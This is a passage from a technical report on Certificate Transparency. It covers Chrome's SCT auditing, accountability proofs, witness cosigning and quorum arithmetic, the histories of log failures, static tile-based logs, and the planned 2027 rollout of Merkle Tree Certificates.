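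The opt-in sample covered few people. In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) announced a plan to extend auditing to everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. The new method would be more private, though not perfectly so. Chrome still does no auditing for people who turn Safe Browsing off, as DeBlasio (2023) confirmed in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*

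Chris Thompson described most of the default method to an MIT doctoral student in Lehmkuhl (2024), *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*:

1. Chrome selects about one connection in 10,000 and picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random.
2. It goes no further if the SCT is on a list of 1,024 popular ones that Google has supplied in advance.
3. Otherwise it computes the hash of the matching log entry and sends Google only the first few bits. According to the Chromium source code, the request carries no cookies.
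4. Google returns the hashes it knows that start with those bits, and Chrome looks for the full hash among them.
5. If the hash is missing, Chrome sends Google a report with the SCT. A copy of Chrome can send no more than three such reports in its lifetime.

Because many entries share the same first bits, Google should not be able to tell which site the user visited. Lehmkuhl pointed out that Chrome's privacy analysis had treated all sites as equally likely to be visited. In one study of web use, more than 95 per cent of page loads went to the million most popular domains. He therefore estimated that a typical request could plausibly refer to only about two sites. DeBlasio agreed that this was an oversight but was not very worried about it. He replied that Chrome samples only one connection in 10,000 and that even two candidates leave a user some plausible deniability.

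By November 2024 the audits had found SCTs for certificates that logs had not published, most recently from a log called Sabre 2025h1 that had missed its merge deadline. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that auditing worked for unintended misbehaviour but "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack". Chrome would have to sample several orders of magnitude more connections to change that, and the loss of privacy would grow with the sample.

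An attacker can also avoid or block the reports. Stark and Thompson warned that an attacker watching a user's traffic might work out whether that user had opted in, and use the rogue certificate only on people who had not. An attacker who controlled the victim's network could block reports, and the first version of Chrome's auditing sent each report only once. In *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports*, Thompson (2020) proposed saving reports and trying again. Chrome's code now allows 15 retries over roughly five days, so an attacker would have to keep blocking for about that long.

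Researchers have looked for ways to audit far more connections without exposing users. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the proposals and found important limitations in many of them. Heimberger's Cloudflare talk, *SCT Auditing*, returned to private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone look up a database entry without the operator learning which one. Newer schemes have appeared since the 2022 review. Lehmkuhl suggested using the technique to audit unpopular sites more often, because Chrome's present method may never reach them. Raising the rate to one in 2,500 for the least popular 5 per cent of visits would quadruple their coverage and, by his estimate, add about 15 per cent to the cost. He thought much heavier sampling of popular sites might also be affordable and could expose targeted attacks there.

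### Who can be blamed, and on what evidence

Treitz and Künnemann asked whether, once a browser has accepted a rogue certificate, Certificate Transparency yields enough evidence to identify everyone responsible and nobody else. They modeled the system in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exists within the model. The attacker in their model controls the network and can corrupt CAs, logs and monitors, but cannot break the cryptography.

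They wanted to protect authenticity, meaning that whenever a browser accepts a certificate, the CA has checked that its contents are true. One dishonest CA is enough to violate this property, so they asked for accountability, which requires the protocol to identify the parties whose departures from the rules caused a violation. They wrote tests that assign blame based on particular combinations of evidence. For example, if a monitor flags a certificate as rogue and a public database lists the intermediate CA that signed it, the test blames the intermediate CA. If the database does not list that CA, the test blames the root CA that certified it without disclosing it. Some test must assign blame whenever a violation occurs, and no test may blame an innocent party or anyone whose part was unnecessary to the attack.

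Plain Certificate Transparency meets this definition only if the logs are honest. Tamarin found an attack in which a corrupt CA issues a rogue certificate and a corrupt log hides it from an honest monitor, so the tests implicate neither the CA nor the log. Each browser accepts logs from seven or eight operators. An attacker who can choose among them needs only two corrupt ones, so the scheme is safe only if no two will collude.

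SCT auditing removes the need for honest logs. The browser sends the auditor the certificate, where the CA's signature is evidence against the CA if it signed something false, and the SCT, where the log's signature is evidence against the log if it failed to publish the certificate as promised. Because both come from the browser, a log cannot suppress them.

Treitz and Künnemann modelled browsers that send their checkpoints to a monitor, which then asks the log for proof that its current tree extends them. This exposes a log that shows different trees to different people, but not whether a CA did anything wrong, because a checkpoint does not contain the certificate. The hidden entry could be a rogue certificate or a legitimate one that the log left out. Blaming a guilty CA therefore still requires honest logs. This result covers only the exchange of checkpoints. SCT Feedback, which Nordberg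 and colleagues had designed to work alongside it, would also have sent certificates back to the sites, whose owners would have known which ones were rogue.

The proofs about SCT auditing assume an honest auditor that knows which certificates are genuine. Google can tell that a certificate is missing from a log, but usually only the domain's owner can tell whether it is rogue. Treitz and Künnemann also modelled an auditor that gives browsers signed receipts, so that a site's owner could later prove that the auditor had ignored a rogue certificate. They called this a demonstration, not a worked-out proposal. They took the correctness of inclusion and consistency proofs as given, and assumed that nobody could tamper with the connection to a log. Otherwise, an attacker could replay an honest log's old answer and make the log look guilty. The model leaves out revocation, which browsers need in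 order to stop accepting a known rogue certificate. It also follows the opt-in version of SCT auditing, where Google receives whole certificates, rather than the default lookup.

The guarantee covers only the certificates that browsers submit for auditing. If each victim's browser submits the certificate with probability *p*, an attack on *n* people will be detected with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Chrome's rate of one in 10,000, and if every report gets through, the chance of detection reaches 50 per cent at about 7,000 victims and 95 per cent at about 30,000. An interception on the scale of DigiNotar's, with requests from nearly 300,000 internet addresses, would almost certainly be detected, but an attack on a single person would have only a one in 10,000 chance of detection.

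## Witnesses that cosign a log's state

With gossip, people learn that a log has shown two histories only after they have relied on one of them. Witnesses check a log's consistency beforehand. A witness is an independent party that remembers a log's last checkpoint and signs a new one only if it extends the old one. Relying parties refuse any checkpoint without enough of these cosignatures.

### The CoSi proposal

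*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed CoSi, a system for any authority whose signature many computers trust, such as a CA, a time server, a software publisher or a log. The authority publishes its public key with a list of witnesses and their public keys. It sends each new statement to the witnesses, who check what they can and sign it. Clients accept the statement only if enough witnesses have signed, for example half of them.

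A thief with the authority's key must therefore either also steal the keys of enough witnesses or show the forgery to honest ones, who can publish it. The cosignatures arrive with the statement, so the client can check them without contacting anyone. The check works even if the attacker controls the victim's internet connection, and it doesn't reveal which sites the victim visits.

Syta and colleagues wanted very large groups of witnesses. The operators of more than 1,000 top-level domains might witness the root of the domain name system, for instance. Collecting separate signatures became too expensive beyond about 256 witnesses, so CoSi merges them into one signature, usually of less than 100 bytes. Each witness *i* has a private key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. G is a fixed, public value in a mathematical group where nobody knows a practical way to get xᵢ back from G^xᵢ. To sign a message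 M:

1. Each witness picks a random secret vᵢ and sends Vᵢ = G^vᵢ.
2. The authority multiplies these values together to get V, then hashes V with M to get a number c.
3. Each witness returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ.
4. The authority adds up the replies to get r. The signature is the pair (c, r).

To verify the signature, a client multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get X and calculates G^r · X^c. The private keys cancel out and leave V, and hashing V with M must give c. The witnesses pass their values up a tree, each combining its own with those from below, so the authority doesn't have to contact each one directly. In tests with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. The largest test had 33,000 witnesses.

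Today's witness networks use the idea on a much smaller scale, with only a handful of operators. Each witness adds its own signature.

### What a witness checks

Google's witnesses and those of Geomys, Valsorda's software maintenance company, follow the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. Each witness has a list of logs and their public keys, and needs to store only the last checkpoint it cosigned for each log.

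1. The log sends its new checkpoint, the size of the last one this witness cosigned, and a consistency proof of at most 63 hashes linking the two.
2. The witness checks that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid.
3. It compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it has, so that the log can try again with the right proof.
4. It verifies the proof. If the log has not grown, it checks that the root hash has not changed either.
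5. It saves the new checkpoint and then returns its cosignature, which includes the time.

The witness must compare the sizes and save the checkpoint in a single step. If two requests overlapped, the one for the smaller tree could finish last and overwrite the larger tree's checkpoint. The witness would then no longer have a checkpoint covering the newest entries, and the log could replace them unnoticed.

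The split view described earlier has two four-entry trees, with roots ABCD and ABXD. A witness that has signed ABCD refuses to sign ABXD because the trees have the same size but different roots. If the operator first adds entries to the ABXD tree, the witness still refuses, because no valid consistency proof links ABCD to the larger tree. An honest witness therefore signs only one of the two histories. It may also keep the refused request, since the log's signature on the second checkpoint could be evidence against the operator.

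The log attaches the cosignatures to its checkpoint and sends relying parties the checkpoint with an inclusion proof. A relying party's policy lists the public keys of the log and the witnesses and the number of cosignatures required, and the relying party can check everything offline. Valsorda used this method in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* for a service that looks up public keys for age, a file encryption tool, by email address. Collecting the cosignatures adds less than a second to publishing a checkpoint.

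### What a cosignature means

A relying party usually sees one checkpoint, with one cosignature from each witness. If that cosignature is the witness's first for the log, the witness had nothing to compare the checkpoint with, and the operator could have rewritten the log the day before. Niels Möller concluded in *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, on the mailing list of the software-signature logging system Sigsum, that a lone cosignature is a claim only about the witness, which has recorded this state and can detect a later attempt to remove an entry. Two cosignatures from the same witness also prove that the larger tree contains everything in the smaller one.

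Rasmus Dahlberg, also on the list, objected that a single cosignature does make a claim about the log. Möller replied that the log's past matters little to somebody deciding whether to accept an entry, and that they need to know the log can't quietly drop the entry afterwards.

The entry must also reach the people who would object to it. Suppose an attacker logs a signature on a doctored software update. The victim's computer finds the signature in a cosigned tree and installs the update. The software's publisher will learn of it only if their monitor reads the same tree. If the victim and the monitor rely on the same witnesses and require enough cosignatures, the log can show them different trees only if some witnesses sign both. If they rely on different witnesses, the log can show each group of witnesses a different tree without any honest witness noticing.

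Möller suggested making the log commit to a checkpoint before it could identify the requesting witness, to make it harder to keep the two groups apart. Under the current protocol, the log contacts the witnesses, so it can always identify them.

A log can also hide entries by giving monitors an old checkpoint. Monitors can catch this by checking the times on the cosignatures. Valsorda's keyserver lacked that check until he added it in about 15 lines of code.

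### How many witnesses are enough

Suppose relying parties and monitors both require cosignatures from *k* of the same *n* witnesses. A log then needs 2*k* cosignatures to get two histories accepted. Honest witnesses sign only one history each, so if all are honest the log can collect at most *n* cosignatures. At least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must therefore sign both histories. With a 5-of-8 policy that is two witnesses, so the policy withstands only one dishonest witness.

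Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, so a log needs at least *k* honest witnesses to keep running despite them. Möller worked out when exactly *k* honest witnesses are also enough to prevent a split view. The other *n* − *k* may all be dishonest, so *n* − *k* must be smaller than 2*k* − *n*, which means *k* must be more than two thirds of *n*.

| Witnesses (*n*) | Smallest safe *k* | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can refuse without stopping the log |
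|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

With fewer than four witnesses, a policy that meets the condition needs signatures from all of them. Syta and colleagues gave an equivalent rule: to withstand *f* faulty witnesses, a system needs 3*f* + 1 in total and must require 2*f* + 1 signatures.

Some policies in use are looser. According to a comment in one of Sigsum's test policies, requiring 2 of 3 witnesses "is intended to give reasonable reliability". But under such a policy, a log needs the help of only one dishonest witness to present a split view. Valsorda's keyserver, a live demonstration, also requires 2 of 3 witnesses. Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys run the witnesses, and Geomys also runs the keyserver. If Geomys altered its witness software, it could show users a tree cosigned by itself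 and Google, and show monitors a different tree cosigned by itself and Mullvad. Valsorda wrote that witnesses protect clients unless a quorum of them colludes with the log, which overstates the protection here because one colluding witness is enough.

Monitors can make up for a loose policy by requiring more cosignatures than relying parties do. If relying parties require *k* of *n* cosignatures and monitors require *m*, a log can show them different histories only if at least *k* + *m* − *n* witnesses sign both. Valsorda gave the example of a 3-of-10 policy. Without stricter monitors, a log could get three honest witnesses to sign one tree and three other honest witnesses to sign another. If monitors require 8 of 10, at least one witness has to sign both. For the keyserver, if monitors required all three cosignatures, the number of dishonest witnesses needed to show different histories would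 rise from one to two. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* acknowledges that monitors may need more cosignatures than clients, but how they would get them is still under discussion.

### Who runs the witnesses

The TrustFabric team, which develops Google's log software, built the first significant witness network, OmniWitness. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the network's participants covered several public logs, including those for Go modules, Android system software and Linux firmware. The participants had trouble keeping their software and lists of logs up to date. The team then built ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device that a custodian plugs in. Its hardware and software are open to inspection, and a public log records its firmware updates. Custodians have 15 of these devices.

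Witnesses can now also follow shared lists of logs on witness-network.org. A log operator asks to join a list, and the witnesses that follow it pick up the change automatically. Valsorda added three lines to the list for test logs, and a handful of witnesses began accepting his keyserver's log. In late 2026 most of these witnesses came with few promises:

- IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, has a testing and a staging witness. It operates both on a best-effort basis and has committed to supporting them until December 2029. Its production witness is under construction and has no launch date.
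- Google's TrustFabric team has development witnesses that "should not be relied upon for any reason", according to Transparency.dev, and one of them is in the keyserver's policy. The team monitors its staging witness, but a failure doesn't page anyone. In April 2026 it was still preparing a production witness.
- Geomys runs a staging witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs", though the company plans to keep it going for the foreseeable future.

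Sigsum has gone furthest towards production use. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first policy built into Sigsum's tools that uses production logs and witnesses. The witnesses belong to Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. The policy published under a given name doesn't change, so a proof that passes today will still pass after Sigsum publishes a stronger policy under another name. Users can check releases of the encryption tool age against the current policy.

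Few other relying parties require cosignatures. Chrome, Firefox and Safari skip inclusion proofs, so they have no checkpoint on which to look for a cosignature. Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed replacement for today's certificates, would have cosigners. Users of Go's log can upload their latest checkpoint to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, which compares it with its own view of the log. This kind of gossip depends on users choosing to upload.

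### Objections to relying on witnesses

A witness checks only that a log has grown without changing or removing earlier entries, so it will cosign a checkpoint that covers a rogue certificate or a doctored update. Syta and colleagues wanted witnesses to do more, such as checking that a publisher had signed only one program file for each version number. Today's witnesses leave this work to monitors. Because witnesses don't need to understand the entries, the same witness can serve almost any log.

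A second problem is that the arithmetic assumes witnesses are independent, and many are not. Transparency.dev counts all 15 ArmoredWitness devices as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric stands behind all of them. Rudberg noted that the three companies in Sigsum's production policy have the same parent. If that parent were dishonest, three witnesses would offer no more protection than one. Separate operators can also share software. IPng's witnesses run OmniWitness, so a bug in Google's code could affect both IPng and TrustFabric.

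Policies can at least avoid counting one operator several times. In the format Valsorda used, a policy can accept a cosignature from any of an operator's machines and count it as one vote. More independence requires more operators, and the best argument that they will come is that a witness needs little computing power or storage. The log supplies the consistency proof, and the witness stores one checkpoint per log. IPng tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. At a 2025 conference described in Transparency.dev's *And that’s a wrap!* (2025), Adit Sachde discussed protecting cloud machines with confidential computing, hardware that shields a running program from the cloud company. Operators could then run witnesses in the cloud instead of on their own hardware. However, there are not yet many production witnesses.

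Requiring cosignatures also means that a log can't publish a checkpoint its users will accept if too few witnesses respond. Existing proofs remain valid, since relying parties check them offline, but new entries have to wait. Under CoSi, the authority could proceed without the missing witnesses and list them in the signature, so that each client could decide whether enough remained. A policy with a lower *k* also lets a log continue with fewer witnesses, but it protects less well against split views.

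Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* is a public test of whether a witness responds. It submits the same one-entry checkpoint each time and checks for a fresh, valid signature. The test can reveal an outage, but a witness that signed everything it received would also pass.

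## How logs have failed and how they were redesigned

Gossip and witnesses guard against a log operator who lies, but nearly all the failures on record have been accidents. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and classifies 16 of them as fatal to the log. Some of the 23 affected two or three logs at once.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
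|---|---|---|
| The log signed an SCT but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the maximum merge delay | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed a checkpoint that conflicted with its other records | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody compromised the log's private key | 1 | 1 |

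Ayer blamed six failures on logs that sign SCTs before adding the certificates, and he suspected the same cause in four more that he could not explain. He traced another six to the use of databases. Two came from configuration mistakes and two from cosmic rays, which can change a bit in a computer's memory. Manual administration, a shortage of resources and a security breach each caused one.

None of the listed causes is deliberate deception by an operator. But the list covers only failures that somebody noticed, and a log that showed a false tree to a single victim would have looked normal to everyone else.

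An accident can also leave the same evidence as an attack. In 2016 an operator reused a live log's signing key for a test log, so one key had signed checkpoints for two different trees. In 2020 another operator connected a test log to the coordination software of its live system and damaged two logs. Outsiders comparing the checkpoints can't tell such a mistake from a split view, so browser makers have to stop relying on the log either way.

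### One flipped bit in Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. Cert Spotter had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and calculated a root hash that did not match the one in the log's signed checkpoint for that size. Ayer described the incident on his blog, agwa.name, in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021).

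Ayer saw the alert the next morning and reported it to the mailing list where browser makers and log operators discuss such problems. Google's engineers had also noticed trouble. Later that day, Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. The log returned a certificate for that entry, but the certificate's hash was not in the tree. DigiCert then reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the checkpoint. Ayer checked this by flipping the bits of the correct hash one at a time until he got a hash that was in the tree. The correct hash began with the byte B7, and the one in the tree with B6.

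DigiCert could not repair the log. Replacing the entry would have required finding an input that produced the wrong hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input for a chosen SHA-256 output. Correcting the tree would have required signing a second checkpoint for the same size with a different root, which would have looked like a split view. In his post to the mailing list, Andrew Ayer contrasted this with an earlier fault in another log, Nimbus 2018, where the operator could make the log return entries that matched the signed checkpoint.

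Someone had to download the certificates and hash them again to find the error. Consistency proofs could not have exposed it, because every later checkpoint extended the tree that contained the wrong hash. A witness of the kind described earlier would have cosigned them all.

DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log stopped taking entries, and CAs had to send their certificates elsewhere. No website broke, because each certificate also carried SCTs from other logs. According to Ayer, seven logs had failed earlier, also without affecting web users.

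Ayer considered log failure the least likely reason for a site to need a new certificate early. When browsers stop trusting a CA, all its customers need new certificates. Several incidents since 2019 had also required CAs to revoke large numbers of faulty certificates, sometimes every active certificate they had issued, and many CAs missed the deadline or refused. He thought the web's inability to replace certificates quickly was a bigger problem than failing logs.

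### A compromised key and another broken log

A key compromise ended another DigiCert log in 2020. Whoever held the key could sign SCTs for certificates that were not in the log and give them any date. Browser makers could have rejected every SCT the log had ever signed, but they treated it like any other retired log.

Ayer defended the choice, arguing that browsers require extra SCTs mainly because careless CAs would otherwise rely on a single log. A certificate with a forged SCT would still need one from a working log, and that log would publish the certificate as long as it was honest. A CA that wanted to hide a certificate would therefore have needed one dishonest log operator instead of two.

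DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that Chrome would retire two more of DigiCert's Yeti logs after database failures that DigiCert could not reverse. On 9 July 2025, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that Chrome would also retire Yeti 2025, which had "encountered unrecoverable errors". CAs had until 24 July to stop using the log for new certificates. Ibarra Lopez suggested that CAs might reissue existing certificates that relied on Yeti 2025, because those certificates had less protection against another log failure.

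### Logs made of fixed files

Ayer mainly recommends that a log return an SCT only after it has signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the certificate. An overloaded log then slows down the CAs that use it, whereas an old-format log would accept more certificates than it could add in time. If the log crashes partway through, the CA never receives the SCT and can try another log.

His second recommendation is to stop using databases. Databases are built to change and delete records, which a log never does. They also have size limits and are slow to recover after a fault. Ayer listed outages of several days in 2022 and 2023 that were prolonged by slow recovery, and one in 2023 that took down three logs for weeks. He estimated that his recommendations, including safeguards against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

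Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that also runs logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Aas (2025) wrote in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that its logs cost nearly seven figures a year in cloud services, mostly because of their databases. Let's Encrypt had split its logs first by year and then by half-year, but each database still held 7 to 10 terabytes. A test log had failed when its database reached a limit of 16 tebibytes. Monitors that tried to read a whole log could overload it. Limiting their reading speed protected the log but delayed the discovery of wrongly issued certificates.

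Filippo Valsorda proposed the alternative, the static-ct-api format, in 2023. The operator publishes the log as ordinary files called tiles, each holding 256 certificates or 256 consecutive hashes from one level of the tree. Each hash in a higher tile summarises a full tile in the layer below, so a hash tile in the bottom layer covers 256 entries, one in the next layer covers 65,536, and four layers can cover about 4.3 billion. To check one entry in a log of a billion, a reader fetches about four hash tiles of 8 kilobytes each and computes the inclusion proof itself.

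A full tile never changes, so web caches can serve copies to everyone. An old-format log calculates a separate answer for each certificate, which makes caching useless. A static log also waits until it has added a CA's submission to the log in a batch before returning the SCT, which includes the entry's position. Anyone who has the SCT can then find the right tiles without asking the operator to look up the certificate. CAs wait a little longer for each SCT, which Aas considered a reasonable tradeoff for eliminating the merge delay.

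Two programs for running static logs are in wide use. Valsorda wrote Sunlight, and Google's TrustFabric team released TesseraCT, which Philippe (2025) presented in *Introducing TesseraCT Alpha*. Sunlight guards against the configuration mistakes of 2016 and 2020 by detecting reused keys and preventing two copies from writing to one log. TesseraCT lets an operator turn off the wait for a stored checkpoint, but Ayer advises against this.

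Running costs have fallen sharply. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) cites Valsorda's figure of about $10,000 a year for Tuscolo, the first static log. Let's Encrypt's bill is only roughly comparable because it covered several logs in the cloud. Lower costs matter because five organisations (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo) run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates. IPng Networks was the first small independent operator to join with static logs.

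Ristić also called logs a bottleneck, because CAs need SCTs before they can issue certificates, and he questioned whether the system was ready for a widespread failure or a deliberate attack. CAs still depend on logs in the new design, and they need spare ones because a static log refuses entries it can't store.

Let's Encrypt replaced its old-format logs, called Oak, with static ones, called Sycamore and Willow. The Oak logs stopped accepting certificates in December 2025, when the replacements were ready (McPherrin, 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*). Let's Encrypt had planned to shut Oak down on 28 February 2026. Chrome's list shows both 2026 Oak logs as retired, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Let's Encrypt 'Willow2027h1'*. By July 2026, Willow's log for the first half of 2027 held 88 million certificates and was growing by about 58,000 an hour.

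### Faults in the new logs

Static logs have also failed. Cloudflare ran a family of logs called Raio on its own software, Azul. On 29 July 2025 it applied to add them to Chrome's and Apple's lists, and about 18 hours later one of them broke. Valenta (2025) explained in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that a code change made nine days earlier had weakened the program's recovery from errors. The log failed to write some tiles, then failed to reload its last good state, and kept running anyway. Nobody could rebuild the missing tiles.

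Cloudflare's monitor recorded the missing files within an hour but sent no alert. Cloudflare learned of the problem the next day from Google's engineers, who credited Ayer with finding it. Cloudflare withdrew its applications, fixed the code and replaced the broken log. The damage was small because Cloudflare had tested the logs with entries copied from Tuscolo and found the bug before browsers recognised the logs.

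Three weeks later Ayer found a second fault in the Raio logs. Some entries were missing part of the chain of certificates that links them to a recognised root. Cloudflare's first fix pointed to files that did not exist, which stopped Ayer's monitor from reading further until Cloudflare corrected it that afternoon. Cloudflare then rewrote the affected tiles, and by early September the logs showed no sign of the fault. It could do this because the chain is stored beside the entry and is not included in its hash. The tree protects only what goes into the hashes, so an operator can change anything else in a tile without breaking a proof.

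TesseraCT's most serious fault affected Halloumi 2026h2, a log run by IPng. A bug caused the log to add incorrect data to its tree at positions 4,357,956 and 4,552,365. As with Yeti 2022, the operator could not undo it. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) recorded the log's retirement on 8 September 2025, about two weeks after IPng started its Halloumi logs.

Later faults in TesseraCT were milder. In December 2025, van Pelt (2025) reported in *Maintenance on IPng's Halloumi and Lipase logs* that the program was not deleting partial tiles, the temporary versions that a log publishes until a tile is full, so IPng's logs kept growing. In *halloumi2026h1 issue*, van Pelt (2026) reported that another Halloumi log returned errors in March 2026 after its small anti-spam database stalled. Static logs still need to recognise duplicate submissions, so they have not entirely eliminated the need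 for databases.

### Certificates that are proofs

A larger change is under way because quantum computers could one day forge the signatures that certificates rely on. Signatures designed to resist them are much bigger. A signature in use today can be as short as 64 bytes, while one made with the new standard ML-DSA-44 takes 2,420. A certificate with two SCTs needs at least three signatures, one from the CA and one from each log. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, an IETF draft by engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, that three ML-DSA-44 signatures would take 7,260 bytes. Logs would grow too, because they store the CA's signature and the site's public key for each entry.

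Extra bytes delay the start of a connection. Cao (2026), in *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte*, found that the delay rises in steps, each time the certificates outgrow what a server can send before waiting for a reply. Merkle Tree Certificates left room for certificate chains two to three times as large before the next step, compared with about 1.6 times for other methods that content delivery networks use to shrink certificates.

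At present a CA signs a certificate and then sends it to logs run by others. Benjamin and colleagues reverse the order, and the CA issues a certificate by logging it:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain.
2. It adds an entry to its own log, which only the CA can write to. The entry has the certificate's details and a hash of the site's public key, but no signature.
3. Every few seconds, the CA signs a checkpoint and one or two subtrees, which are branches of the tree that together cover the new entries. By signing a subtree it certifies every entry in it.
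4. Cosigners check that the log has only grown, and sign the same subtrees. Some of them, called mirrors, also keep and publish a copy of the log.
5. The CA gives the site a certificate made up of the details, an inclusion proof that leads from the entry to the subtree, and the cosignatures.

The browser hashes the details, follows the proof up to the subtree and checks that the CA and enough cosigners have signed it. This design eliminates SCTs, precertificates and the merge delay.

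One signature now covers thousands of certificates, but each certificate must still include it. Benjamin and colleagues considered a CA that issues 4.4 million certificates an hour and signs every two seconds. Each subtree covers about 2,500 certificates, and the inclusion proof takes 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. With two ML-DSA-44 signatures, the total is 5,224 bytes, a modest saving on 7,260 bytes.

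The larger saving comes from a second version of the certificate with no signatures. At intervals, such as every hour, the CA marks the current size of its log as a landmark. Browser makers check that enough cosigners agree with it and send the hashes of the new subtrees to their browsers in the background. A site can then send the certificate's details and a proof leading to a hash the browser already has. In the same example, the proof takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. If certificates last seven days, the browser stores at most 338 hashes for each CA, or about 11 kilobytes. A browser that has not received the latest landmarks needs the longer, signed version, so sites have to keep both.

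### What the cosigners have to guarantee

A CA could issue such a certificate from a tree that it signs and shows only to its victim. Google therefore overstated the guarantee in its announcement, *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), which said that issuing one without including it in a public tree was impossible. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledged that a CA's signature alone does not make a certificate visible to monitors, and advised browsers to require other cosigners as well.

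A witness cosigns without reading the entries, so it will sign even if the CA refuses to publish some of them. A mirror cosigns only after it has the entries, so a browser that requires a mirror's signature would reject a hidden certificate. Monitors also have less to download, because each certificate is in one log and that log's mirrors all hold the same data. Today a monitor typically downloads the same certificate from several logs.

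If a CA withholds an entry, browsers can still block the certificate. In the new design, a certificate's serial number combines the log's number with the entry's position in the log, so anyone who knows which positions are missing also knows the serial numbers. A browser maker could therefore revoke a whole range of entries without having seen any of them. DigiNotar, by contrast, could not revoke 198 of its rogue certificates because it had only their names.

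The drawbacks affect people who study certificates. Logs would contain hashes of public keys instead of the keys themselves, so researchers looking for weak keys would have to collect the keys from the sites. CAs could also delete entries some time after they expire. If CAs kept expired entries for six months, a domain owner who started monitoring would find only about six months of expired certificates.

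A fault like the one in Yeti 2022 would also have different consequences. CAs can currently submit to any log, so others take over when one breaks. Under the new design, each CA depends on its own log, and if the CA signs a wrong hash, its cosigners may be unable to sign anything further. Benjamin and colleagues therefore let a CA keep a numbered series of logs and move to the next one after a failure. They also recommended limiting the log numbers that browsers accept, because a dishonest CA could otherwise hide entries in a log that nobody was watching.

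### The schedule for 2027

Google has no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with quantum-resistant signatures in Chrome. It has been testing Merkle Tree Certificates with Cloudflare on real traffic, each backed by an ordinary certificate in case of trouble. In the first quarter of 2027, it intends to invite organisations that had a usable log in Chrome before February 2026 to issue the first public Merkle Tree Certificates. In the third quarter, it plans to open to other CAs a separate root store that holds only quantum-resistant certificates.

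*Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) sets out the rules for Chrome's test programme, which give an idea of what Google will require. Certificates may last 7 or 47 days. The version of the certificate with signatures needs at least two, one from the CA and one from a recognised mirror, and Clements wrote that this would also apply in production. Logs and mirrors must be available 99 per cent of the time and keep entries for at least 14 days after the certificates expire.

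Requiring only two signatures gives weak protection, because a dishonest CA would need the help of only one mirror to hide a certificate. Today, a CA that runs no log itself needs the help of two log operators. The test rules also don't state that the mirror must belong to a different company. Apple has since committed to Merkle Tree Certificates with a three-cosignature rule and a seven-day validity rule, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). Three ML-DSA-44 signatures and a proof would take about 7,600 bytes, slightly more than the arrangement they replace. Under such a rule, the size saving would have to come from the version without signatures.

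CAs have begun to prepare. Let's Encrypt chose Merkle Tree Certificates in a roadmap of 3 June 2026 (Tech Times, *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates*, 2026). Cloudflare is setting up its own CA and has applied to four root programs (Zorz, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, 2026). In December 2026 it moved the deadline for its full switch to quantum-resistant cryptography from 2029 to the end of 2027. Ferreira (2026), in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, linked the change to worries that AI will help to break today's methods. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027 (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Quantum-resistant methods already protect the exchange of encryption keys in 73 per cent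 of human connections to its network, but those connections still use conventional certificates to identify the website.

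## Who reads the logs, at what cost, and what they miss

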